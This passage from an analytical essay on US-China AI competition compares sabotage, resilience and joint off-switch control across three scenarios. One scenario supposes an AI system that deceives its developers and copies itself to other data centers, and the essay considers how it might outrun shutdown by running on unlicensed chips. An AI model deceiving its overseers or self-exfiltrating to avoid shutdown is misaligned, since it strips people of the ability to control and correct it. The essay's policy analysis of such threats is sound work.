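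Suppose an American recursion needs nine months to produce something that threatens China's ability to retaliate, and China discovers it after two. China has seven months left, but the new submarines, decoys and mobile missiles it needs would take three years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues more generally that nuclear weapons only give a state time to invest in a more secure deterrent, and that a state without comparable AI cannot do so fast enough.

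The case for exposure is strongest here if China can detect the recursion early and sabotage works. But an attack that set the Americans back by six months would give China only 13 months, and it would take five such attacks to give it the full three years. Sabotage would therefore have to lead to a negotiated halt. An off-switch would be safer, as long as the American government had not disconnected it. If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a state that fell behind in AI, China could survive the American lead, and resilience would again be better than an attack.

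In the last case, an American company's AI system begins deceiving its developers and copying itself to other data centers. Joint control does best, because both governments would want to shut the system down and neither would have to attack the other. Sytsma and Moon find that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but not by a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first. The advantage of joint control assumes that someone notices the problem while the system still depends on chips that the switch can turn off. If the system could run on a few thousand unlicensed chips, only an earlier limit that prevented its development would have helped.

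Resilience has mixed effects when an owner loses control of its AI. Participants in Smith and colleagues' exercise on rogue AI agents wanted tougher infrastructure, tools for quickly analyzing AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan, all in place before a crisis. These measures would limit the damage, but dispersing a project and protecting it against foreign sabotage would also make it harder for anyone to shut down after its owner lost control.

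A government would have to choose without knowing which case it was in. Chessen warns that committing too early or too late closes off options. Stronger power grids and hospitals would help in all three cases, while hardening the AI project itself would help most in the slow race and could do harm in the other two. An off-switch would be most valuable in an emergency, but the two governments would have to agree on it and install it during the slow race, when it would seem least urgent.
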